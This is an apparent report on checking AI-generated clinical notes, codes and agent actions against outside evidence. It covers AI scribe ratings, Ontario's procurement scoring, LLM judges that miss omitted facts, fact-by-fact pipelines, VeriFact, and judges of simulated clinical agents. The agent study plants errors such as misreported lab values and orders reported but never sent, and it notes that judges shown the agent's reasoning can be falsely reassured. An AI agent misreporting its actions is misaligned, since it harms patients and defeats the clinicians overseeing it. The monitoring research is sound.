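Many studies of scribes have people rate the notes instead of counting errors. The raters use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which gives up to five points each for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organization and brevity.

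The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, used a version with ten qualities and a maximum of 50 points. According to HealthDay (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who wrote them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes averaged 20.3.

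Of the ten qualities, thoroughness had the largest average gap, at 1.23 points out of five. This is good evidence that the AI scribes left out more than people did when both worked from the same recordings. But the raters saw unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led one of the earlier audits, told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the notes that go into patients' charts after doctors edit them.

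A total score gives little information about which facts are missing. A note that omits a penicillin allergy might lose two points for thoroughness (4% of the total) and gain them back for better organization.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found a similar pattern for accuracy when it compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The scribe's notes were slightly less accurate than the clinicians' (4.67 points against 4.83) but better organized (4.67 against 3.89), and their total score was higher. They also scored higher for thoroughness, the reverse of the result in the veterans' study. One possible reason for the difference is that clinicians write shorter notes in a busy clinic than people do when they know researchers will grade them.

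In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues evaluated a scribe made by Suki AI, where several of them worked. Reviewers preferred its notes to physicians' notes by 47% to 39%, although they reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes of all six scribes it tested as good to excellent but still found omissions.

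The ratings may also depend heavily on the rater. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' PDQI-9 scores correlated at only 0.07.

### How Ontario chose its scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which health care providers can buy an AI scribe. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency scored the vendors.

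| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average among approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Clinical format, including transcription of several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| All criteria, including those not shown | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points to be approved, with no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still earn up to 510 points and be approved. The approved vendors earned 91% of the points for format but only 60% for accuracy.

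To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor recordings of the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. Of the 20 approved scribes, 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine made something up. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. But two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate for ordinary visits.

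The auditor's test doesn't measure how often today's scribes make errors. Will Falk, a health care consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the auditor had described products from 2024 rather than current use. But the notes Fox and colleagues collected in June and August 2026 also contained invented findings, wrong drugs and missing facts. Falk also objected that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes, and the responsible minister stressed that humans remain part of the process, according to CP24 (2026).

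The auditor recommended that the software require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into this. The confirmation would be another check of form, because it would record that the doctor clicked a button but not whether they compared the note with the conversation.

Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave accuracy enough, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future. A minimum score for accuracy would probably do more than a modest increase in weight, because even if accuracy counted for 10% of the total, a vendor could score zero on it and still pass.

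### Five hundred pairs of notes

A hospital can also have an LLM judge compare each note with its transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also conducted the census, tested whether this finds missing facts. Because clinicians' reference notes turned out to contain errors, they listed the facts in each transcript and corrected a note until it contained the essential ones. They then made copies with one error each, removing a fact in 298 copies and adding or altering a statement in 202. The main test used 495 of the 500 pairs of corrected and altered notes, and 112 clean notes.

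They tried eight designs for the judge, covering every combination of three choices:

- It checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure, *paired discrimination*, works like the AUROC in Farrow's test of rubrics, so guessing scores 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts. The table shows four of the designs.

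| What the judge checks and how it answers | Added or altered content | Missing facts | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

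The last two columns matter more in practice, because a hospital has only one version of each note. The third design found the most missing facts, but it also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes. Discarding every flagged note would lower the odds of a missing fact among the rest by only about 15%.

Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are hard to catch because the note contains nothing for the judge to check. The judge can search the transcript for support for an invented symptom, but to notice a missing one it has to work out which of several dozen facts in the transcript is not in the note. They cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which language models had both the original and the edited document. The models found insertions far more easily than deletions. They improved when researchers marked where text was missing, but a hospital can't add such markers without already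 knowing what is missing.

These results come from one family of models, with reasoning switched off to keep costs low. When Fox and colleagues ran two of the designs on a Gemini model, the difference between added and missing content remained, but one design flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with a missing fact and only 1% to 4% of the clean ones. That model can't run without reasoning, so the improvement could come from either the reasoning or the model itself.

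### Remedies that did little

The three design choices were attempts to fix the problem. Asking the judge about completeness made it flag more notes of both kinds, while asking for a score made it flag fewer of both. Asking it eight times raised paired discrimination on missing facts by an average of 0.036.

A fourth remedy was to reword the prompt of a judge in commercial use, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't improve paired discrimination, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised paired discrimination to 0.556. The judge then flagged 25.6% of the notes with a missing fact, up from 13.1%, while the share of clean notes it flagged stayed at 12.1%. This was an improvement, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

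The fifth was to have an optimizer called GEPA rewrite the prompt, test each version and keep those that scored better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes. Another scored 0.4 points higher on new notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Letting the judge reason before answering helped more. On 151 held-out pairs, paired discrimination on missing facts rose from 0.570 to 0.670 for a judge that gave one score for both support and completeness. It rose by more on added and altered content, so the gap between those errors and missing facts widened.

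### From one open question to a list of checks

The approach that partly worked replaces "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline with four main steps:

1. A language model lists the important facts in the transcript, without access to the note. On average it lists about 39.
2. Another call removes facts that are duplicates or that the transcript doesn't support, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the others.
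3. The judge decides for each fact whether it is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

If the clinician asked about allergies and the patient reported one to penicillin, the third step is to check whether the note records it. The judge can do this by searching the text, so nobody has to notice the omission first.

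The last step applies a rule to individual facts because an average would hide the omission. With 38 facts, one missing fact lowers the share present by less than three percentage points, and even clean notes lack a few minor facts. With the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate on the set-aside pairs, the rule found 20.6% of the notes with a missing fact, while a cut-off on the average found 7.6%.

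The second method uses a single prompt. One of GEPA's rewritten prompts told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each in the note, but the judge had nowhere to write out these steps because reasoning was switched off. Fox and colleagues ran the prompt again with reasoning switched on and flagged every note that scored below 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
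|---|---|---|
| Notes with a missing fact flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a missing critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | 45 cents | About 5 cents per call |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single prompt's detection and false alarm rates come from a majority vote of three calls, so reproducing them would cost about 15 cents a note. Discarding the flagged notes would lower the odds of a missing fact among the rest by about 23% with the pipeline and 33% with the single prompt. Both methods are better than the ordinary judges, but they would still pass most notes with a missing fact. Their false alarm rates were also much higher on real scribe notes, at 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt.

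The benefit of listing facts is clearer for the pipeline than for the single prompt. Giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list raised paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.786. The single prompt reached 0.669, no better than the ordinary judge with the same amount of reasoning. Its advantage was giving nearly all clean notes a perfect score, which made a simple cut-off possible. Nobody tested whether the ordinary judge would do the same.

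The pipeline may also have had an advantage because it checks a list of facts, and Fox and colleagues built the test notes from such lists. But a simpler program that also checks a list of facts, using different prompts, reached 0.801 on the same pairs, so the result doesn't depend on their particular pipeline.

Checking that facts are present is a poor way to find invented ones, since adding a false statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. On added or altered content, the pipeline's average score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661, below all eight ordinary designs. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a second judge to check whether the transcript supports the note. The single prompt did well on both kinds of error, with 0.978 on added or altered content.

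Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo and declare that they build evaluation tools commercially, so they could benefit from evidence that common judges fail and that their own pipeline does better. In a blinded comparison, the lead author, a physician, sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed. However, not all their results favour the company. The commercial judge whose wording they changed was their own, and the cheaper single prompt found more omissions than the pipeline. They also published the note pairs, prompts and verdicts, so other researchers can repeat the test.

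### When the fact is still somewhere in the note

Both methods fail almost completely when a fact is missing from one part of the note but appears in another. Suppose a doctor finds that a patient's abdomen is tender under the right ribs. A good note records this under the examination and again in the assessment, as a reason to suspect gallbladder disease. If the scribe leaves it out of the examination, a judge that checks whether the note mentions the tenderness will find it in the assessment and count it as present.

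The pipeline flagged none of the 57 pairs like this in the test set. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its false alarm rate on clean notes. It flagged 53% of pairs in which no trace of the fact remained.

Such repetition is normal in clinical notes. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once. Repetition also affected the census. A language model reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions and found that 10 had failed because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

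These omissions lose the least information, and it's often reasonable to say that nothing is missing, since a doctor who reads the whole note will find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the examination would get the wrong impression, as would anyone relying on a program that reads only the allergy field. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong in it, but they haven't tested this.

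## Which verification designs catch content errors?

Fox and colleagues' judges found more facts missing from the note once they had a list of facts from the transcript to look for. That result fits the broader proposition that a check can find content errors only if it uses evidence about the content from outside the output. The evidence could be the source, a second record of the same events, a known answer or an observed result, such as an order that appears in a hospital's system.

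Catching a content error generally requires evidence from outside the output, but some outputs contradict themselves. If a claim is for a 78-year-old who gave birth, a reviewer can tell from the claim alone that something is wrong, but not what. General knowledge also counts as outside evidence. A pharmacist can recognize a tenfold overdose without opening the patient's record, but medical knowledge alone can't establish that a patient's stroke happened two years ago.

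### Reading the record a second time

In blind re-abstraction, a second person codes or extracts the same record without seeing the first person's answers. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, describe a careful version from a US study of newborns with opioid withdrawal. Staff at 30 sites copied up to 312 items per infant from medical records into a research database. The checks worked as follows:

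1. A second staff member at the site re-abstracted the first three cases, and then one random case out of every 25.
2. A program compared the two sets of entries and listed every difference.
3. Both staff members went through the list with the study's coordinators on a video call and looked up each disputed item in the record.
4. A difference counted as an error only if the first person's entry didn't match the record.

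In 215 cases, the program found 2,394 differences, and the lookups confirmed 573 of them (24%) as errors. In the other 1,821, the first entry was right. Sometimes the second person had made the mistake, and some differences were probably trivial, because the program flagged any inconsistency. Without the lookups, the check would have flagged 3.8% of the correct fields and made the error rate look four times as high as it was.

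The 573 errors were about 1.2% of all fields, or 3.0% of the fields that contained an entry. The second figure is more informative, since two people can easily agree to leave a field blank when it doesn't apply. Garza and colleagues report that the error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each round of checks. They credit the feedback, but the study had no comparison group, and staff may have improved through practice alone.

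As in the coding audits, two people can make the same mistake. The coordinators looked up only the differences, so 573 is a minimum.

The rule for settling differences strongly affects the result. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, Zafirah, Nur and colleagues (2018) had a senior coder with more than 30 years of experience recode 464 records at a Malaysian teaching hospital. They describe no blinding. Where the two sets of codes differed, they took the senior coder's as correct, subject to review by experts in the payment system. By this standard, 89.4% of the records had at least one error, and 49.8% had a wrong primary diagnosis.

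This seems to be the earlier Malaysian study whose high error rate Azzeri and colleagues attributed partly to secondary diagnoses, but the 49.8% covers only primary diagnoses. The procedure may explain some of the gap, because a reviewer who can see the original codes, and whose own codes are treated as correct by default, doesn't have to show that the original was indefensible.

Rereading records is expensive, so managers may prefer to judge coding by figures they can calculate from the codes. Hennessy, Quan and colleagues (2010), in *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?*, used both approaches in Calgary. They calculated six indicators for 422,618 coded hospital stays, including the number of diagnoses per record and the number of vague codes. Two nurses who had worked as coders then checked patients' charts for 32 conditions, and the researchers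 compared the results with the codes for 1,292 stays.

The largest hospital's codes did not agree with the charts consistently better than the other hospitals' codes, although it listed 5.0 diagnoses per record and they listed just under 4. It also treated sicker patients, who have more conditions to code, so the higher count need not mean more thorough coding. Agreement varied far more by condition than by hospital. On the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it ranged from 0 for anemia from blood loss at the smaller hospitals to 1 for HIV in some groups, although both extremes came from rare conditions. None of the six indicators could have shown which conditions had unreliable codes.

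### Comparing one record with another

Corroboration replaces the second reading with a record that already exists, as in HHS OIG's rule that an acute stroke should also appear on a hospital claim. The second record should come from a separate event. A pharmacy claim exists because someone dispensed a drug, so the lack of a claim can cast doubt on a diagnosis that calls for that drug. A later note copied from an earlier one adds no evidence. Corroboration works only for conditions that produce other records, and many minor or untreated ones don't.

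The second record may also be incomplete. A test of software that checks hospital summaries gives some idea of how much this matters.

### Splitting a text into claims

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks a text about a patient against the patient's clinical notes. A language model splits both the text and the notes into short claims. For each claim in the text, the program retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant claims from the notes. The language model then decides whether the retrieved claims support the claim in the text, fail to support it or don't address it.

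One AI-written summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure and came off the ventilator soon afterwards, so the program marked the claim as not supported.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians judged 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three of them judged each statement, and VeriFact's answer was compared with their majority verdict. For AI-written summaries, the two agreed on 88.8% of short claims and 92.7% of whole sentences.

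Agreement depended heavily on how much evidence the program retrieved. With the same language model and search method, agreement on short claims was 70.9% when the program retrieved five statements from the notes and 88.8% when it retrieved 50. When it could retrieve 50 but only from the current hospital stay, agreement was 83.6%.

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, because it agreed with a majority verdict on 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5% of short claims. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians. The two figures cover different units of text, and they also measure different kinds of agreement. A majority verdict is more stable than one person's, so a single clinician would probably agree with it more often than with a colleague.

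Overall agreement is also a poor measure of error detection, because most claims in the AI-written summaries were supported. When at least one of the three clinicians marked a claim as unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. A two-to-one split leaves one agreeing pair out of three, so the clinicians were seldom unanimous that a claim was unsupported. This disagreement about which claims are errors makes it hard to measure any program's detection rate.

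VeriFact did worse on summaries written by the patients' own doctors. When the verdicts were reduced to "supported" or "not supported", agreement on short claims fell from 89.3% for AI-written summaries to 79.2%. The doctors had talked to the patients and read notes from other wards that were missing from the test data, so VeriFact had only an incomplete record to check their summaries against. If a doctor adds something true to an AI draft that isn't in the notes, a program like this may well flag it.

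VeriFact doesn't check for missing facts, and it treats everything in the notes as true. Chung and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis can persist in old notes after doctors have corrected it, and the program can still retrieve it as support. Splitting sentences into separate claims can also create nonsense. One sentence that listed several tests and several negative findings became the claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eye.

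The program runs on one computer with four graphics cards. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the same task, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. A typical AI-written summary contained 28 claims, so at that pace one clinician would need over an hour to check it. A doctor who knew the patient would be faster.

### Comparing the whole output with its input

A simpler design gives a language model the source and the whole output and asks how risky the differences are. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, tested this on 840 outputs from six tasks, such as summarizing a radiology report or translating a hospital summary into Spanish. They had told the model that wrote the outputs to include errors of a randomly chosen severity, from none to dangerous. Twelve physicians who didn't know about these instructions graded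 the outputs from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as unsafe.

Aali and colleagues also trained several models for the task without using physicians' grades. GPT-4o wrote a clean and a degraded version of each text and then graded both. The researchers kept only the examples whose grades closely matched the intended damage and trained the models on those.

| Model | Unsafe outputs flagged, before → after training | Safe outputs flagged, before → after training |
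|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5% → 79.2% | 13.9% → 9.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 78.4% → 84.8% | 19.3% → 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% → 83.9% | 35.7% → 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6% → 91.9% | 4.0% → 44.0% |

Training improved GPT-4o Mini on both measures. GPT-4o flagged fewer outputs after training, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B went from flagging almost nothing to flagging nearly half of the safe outputs.

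More than half of the test outputs were unsafe. If only 5% were, about 24% of untrained GPT-4o's warnings would be correct.

One task seems to count against the proposition about outside evidence. A model answered a patient's question about a medicine, with no source to compare the answer with. Untrained GPT-4o still graded these answers about as well as those in its best tasks, presumably because it had already learned enough about common medicines. General knowledge can therefore replace a source when the question is about medicine in general, but checking an answer about one patient requires that patient's record.

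### A second pass over proposed codes

Yuan and colleagues applied a similar idea to diagnosis codes. After one model proposes a code, software collects the codes close to it in the ICD-10-CM tree and the alphabetical index. A second model call compares their descriptions with the clinical note and picks the best match. In one case, the first model gave the code for pain in the right knee, M25.561, to a patient with pain in the left knee. The second pass changed it to M25.562.

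When the researchers made sure the right code was among the candidates, the verifier picked it 82.2% of the time. The effect on the final codes was much smaller. The table shows F1 scores, with a ceiling that assumes a perfect choice from the candidates.

| Model that proposed the codes | F1 before | F1 after | Ceiling | Before as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, an older coding system | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 78% |
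| Claude Haiku 3 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3, after extra training | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 | 85% |

The last column helps explain the pattern. A verifier corrects some wrong codes but also replaces some right ones. If it picks the right code 82% of the time when that code is available, the final score should be about 82% of the ceiling. The verifier therefore helps only if the initial model scored below that level, as the first two did. This calculation is rough because F1 is not a simple share of codes, but it fits the results fairly well.

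Yuan and colleagues describe a gain of up to 16 points from untrained Haiku 3 without verification to trained Haiku 3 with verification. Training accounts for about 15 of those points.

The second pass also can't add a diagnosis that the first model missed, because it searches only near the proposed codes. In another case, the first model proposed a code for abnormal lead in the blood, when the right code was for an unspecified abnormality in blood chemistry. The verifier chose a vaguer code that was closer in meaning to the right one but still in the wrong branch. The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. A newer verifier might well choose better, but a newer first model would also propose better codes, so the verifier would have to be more accurate to help.

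### Checking what an AI agent did

Some language models now work as *agents*, which take actions in other software as well as writing text. In a hospital's record system, an agent might look up a laboratory result and order a drug. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well LLM judges and fixed rules find errors in such work. It is the most direct test of the proposition because the same judges assessed the same work with different amounts of evidence.

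Two agents attempted 315 tasks in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles and about 785,000 records. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program that applied rules to each step. Scripted solutions supplied the missing runs, mostly for drug orders, for a total of 193 correct runs.

Ghafouri then made 416 copies, each with one of eight types of error. When an error changed a request for data, Ghafouri ran the changed request so that the copy contained the system's actual response. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as fields in a different order. Six open-weight models each judged every run separately under eight combinations of evidence and instructions, producing 32,112 verdicts.

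The main measure is

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A judge that flags everything has a Δ of 0, as does one that flags nothing. If an error doesn't change anything the judge can see, the expected Δ is also 0, however capable the judge is.

| What the judge sees | Δ, errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Δ, errors that change it | Correct runs flagged |
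|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

These rows all use an instruction to examine each step. Seeing the final answer did not help the judges detect errors, even when the error had changed that answer. If an agent reports a potassium level of 4.1 and the true value is 3.1, both look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the laboratory result. Judges who saw only the answers caught many faulty runs, but only because they flagged so many runs overall, including more than half of the correct ones.

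Adding the system's responses raised Δ by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values. It also cut the false alarm rate from 39% to 7%, apparently because the judges could then confirm that the agent's actions were justified.

Giving the judges the agent's own reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. Some of the planted errors put the false value in both the reasoning and the answer, and this agreement may have reassured the judges. Changing the instructions mattered much less than changing the evidence, and never moved Δ by more than 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same.

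### Rules and judges miss different errors

Ghafouri also compared the judges with the benchmark's grader, which has reference answers, and with the stricter program. The judges saw everything, including the agent's reasoning. The program needs no reference answers and uses the full patient record to check the patient's identity, the required lab tests, the dose, the reported values and whether the agent sent the orders it claimed to have sent. The table gives the share of errors each method found.

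| Planted error | Cases | Grader | Rule program | Average judge | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action on the wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Right number with the wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
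| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The wrong codes most closely resemble the diagnosis codes that pass a terminology check. The rule program had no rule for them and caught none. The judges caught nearly all of them, probably because they could compare the code with the test or drug in the task.

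More evidence would not have helped judges catch some misreported values. In a review of 40 runs that judges had called safe, judges acknowledged in nine explanations that the reported value contradicted the record, but still accepted the run. They needed a rule that any such contradiction is a failure.

Flagging a run when either the rule program or the majority of judges objected raised detection to 97%. Adding more judges helped much less because they tended to miss the same errors. The best single judge had a Δ of 0.81, and all six together reached about 0.85. Medical training didn't guarantee better results. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge caught all nine.

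The rule program's false alarm rate on the correct runs is zero by design, because a run had to pass the program to count as correct. The agents' unedited runs are a better test. The program flagged only nine of the 587 that the grader had accepted. In each of those nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

Warnings would still be unreliable where errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. The tasks were short, each faulty run had one artificial error, and the judges didn't include leading commercial models.

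### Looking at the result itself

The judges and rules in this study assessed the orders the agents tried to place. They couldn't check whether those orders reached the patient's record, because the simulated server acknowledges an order without saving it.

A *state-based check* reads the record before the agent starts and again after it finishes, then compares the changes with those the task required. It doesn't depend on the agent's account, so it should catch an order that the agent reported but never sent, or one that went to the wrong patient.

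A check of only the final record would miss unsafe steps that led to the right result. An agent that orders potassium without checking the patient's level leaves the same record as one that checks first. Even if the order is right for this patient, the next patient's level might already be too high. The benchmark's grader has this weakness, since it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check.

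Testing an agent this way requires a resettable copy of the system and a known correct outcome for each task. In live use nobody knows the correct outcome, but software can still confirm that each order the agent reports is in the system, with the stated dose and patient. Running an output also can't show that it is correct unless the correct outcome is known. The three-hour calendar entry in Ray's test, for example, would run without an error message.

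### When a doctor signs off

Many hospitals rely on a doctor to read and approve AI drafts. Biro and colleagues tested this practice in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in a simulation received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The researchers checked whether the physicians fixed the errors in four of the drafts before sending them.

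Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range covers the four drafts, each error got past 65% to 75% of the physicians. Medical Economics describes the missed mistakes as serious.

The study was small, and it counted physicians who noticed an error but corrected it badly as having missed it. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and physicians may read less carefully and miss more where errors are rarer.

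The treating doctor may have evidence that no program has, such as a memory of the conversation, but a fluent reply can seem right to a busy doctor who doesn't open the chart, even when it is wrong.

Careful reading also uses up the time the draft was supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, and that reviewing and editing might offset the gain. At the pace of Chung and colleagues' clinicians, looking up even one claim would take more than 20 seconds. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a later analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often lacked clinical context and could add editing work.

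### The designs compared

| Design and study | Evidence it uses | Errors found | False alarms | Main blind spot | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-abstraction (Garza and colleagues) | The record, read again | 573 in 215 cases, a minimum | 3.8% of correct fields, before lookup | Errors both people make | A second full reading |
| Corroboration (HHS OIG's stroke rule) | Other claims | Unknown share | Few of the flags | Conditions that leave no other trace | One rule per condition |
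| Claim by claim (Chung and colleagues) | Clinical notes | 88.8% agreement with clinicians on all claims | Included in the agreement figure | Missing facts, errors in the notes | Computing time |
| Whole text (Aali and colleagues, untrained GPT-4o) | The input | 83.5% | 13.9% | Errors in the input | One model call |
| Second pass over codes (Yuan and colleagues) | The note and nearby codes | F1 changes by −0.1 to +5.6 | Replaces some right codes | Diagnoses the first pass missed | One call per code |
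| Rules plus judges (Ghafouri) | The system's responses and the patient record | 97% | About 6% for an average judge alone | Errors no rule covers and most judges miss | Writing the rules, several model calls |
| Sign-off (Biro and colleagues) | Whatever the doctor consults | 25% to 35% | Unknown | Plausible errors | A doctor's time |

The detection rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different errors. Ghafouri used single, clear-cut faults in short tasks, and Aali and colleagues used errors produced by instructions to degrade a text. Garza and colleagues counted mistakes that staff had made in real work, which are probably harder to find. Comparisons within a study are safer. Both VeriFact and Ghafouri's judges improved greatly when given more evidence, with no change to the model.

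### Combining the checks on 1,000 records

A hospital can use cheap checks to decide where to use expensive ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital has coded 1,000 patient records and 100 have the wrong main diagnosis.

First, a form check returns 20 records with invalid or incomplete codes to the coders. They reopen the patients' charts to fix the codes and also correct six wrong diagnoses. All 1,000 records now pass the check, but 94 are still wrong.

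Corroboration rules then compare the diagnoses with other claims and flag 40 records, 30 of which have wrong diagnoses. The remaining 960 records contain another 64 wrong diagnoses.

Next, the hospital draws a random sample of 120 from those 960 records and mixes them with the 40 flagged ones. A second coder codes all 160 without seeing the original codes or knowing which records were flagged, since that knowledge could lead the coder to expect an error. A third person settles any differences by checking the patient's record. Suppose this process finds 90% of the errors.

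| Step | Records a coder has to open | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Wrong diagnoses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Form gate | 20 | 6 | 94 |
| Re-abstraction of flagged records | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| Re-abstraction of the random sample | 120 | 7 | 60 |

Motzfeldt and colleagues cite half an hour per inpatient case. At that rate, coding the 160 records a second time takes 80 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 records. If the hospital had picked all 160 at random, it would have found about 14 errors instead of 34.

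The random sample finds few errors for the work involved, but it is the only step that estimates how many remain among the unflagged records. It found seven errors in 120 records (5.8%), which suggests about 56 among the 960. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 110. A hospital that re-abstracted only the flagged records would correct 27 errors and have no way of knowing that 67 remained.

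The hospital can set a limit on errors in advance, as Garza and colleagues did, and recode more records if the sample exceeds it. It can also use the errors in the sample to write new rules. For example, if four of the seven errors involve the wrong side of the body, a program can search the other 840 records for diagnoses whose side doesn't match the surgeon's claim.

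## How can you tell whether a check really catches content errors?

The plan for the invented hospital assumed that a second coder finds 90% of the wrong diagnoses. A real hospital can't know that figure for its own coders or software until it tests them. The usual test has three steps:

1. Collect outputs that careful reviewers have confirmed to be sound.
2. Copy each one and plant a known error in the copy, such as a wrong dose or a deleted allergy.
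3. Run the check on both sets and count how many outputs it flags in each.

Testers plant content errors in copies of the outputs, so they know which copies the check should flag. The share of flawed copies it flags is the detection rate, and the share of originals it flags is the false alarm rate.

A check's detection rate means very little unless the check is also run on the sound versions of the same outputs. Fox and colleagues tried a program that lists about 62 facts from the transcript of a consultation and flags the clinical note unless it fully covers them all. The program flagged 99.0% of the notes with a missing fact, but it also flagged 98.7% of the clean ones, because hardly any good note covers every listed fact.

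It also helps to test the check on harmless edits. If a language model rewrote only the flawed copies, a check might react to the rewriting instead of the error. Sharma and colleagues ran a rephrasing test on radiology scores that served this purpose, but the comparison would have been cleaner if they had used the same reports for the rephrasing and the planted errors.

The planted errors need checking too. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, a panel of language models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. If the notes that still contained the fact had stayed in the test, a check could have been marked wrong for not reporting the fact as missing.

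The mix of errors also limits what a test can show. The language model in Sharma's test mainly swapped left and right or turned findings into their opposites, so a score that performed well on that test might still miss a wrong measurement.

### Beating a twin and flagging a single output

Suppose a judge scores five notes from 0 to 100, along with a copy of each that contains one error.

| Note | Original | Copy with an error |
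|---|---|---|
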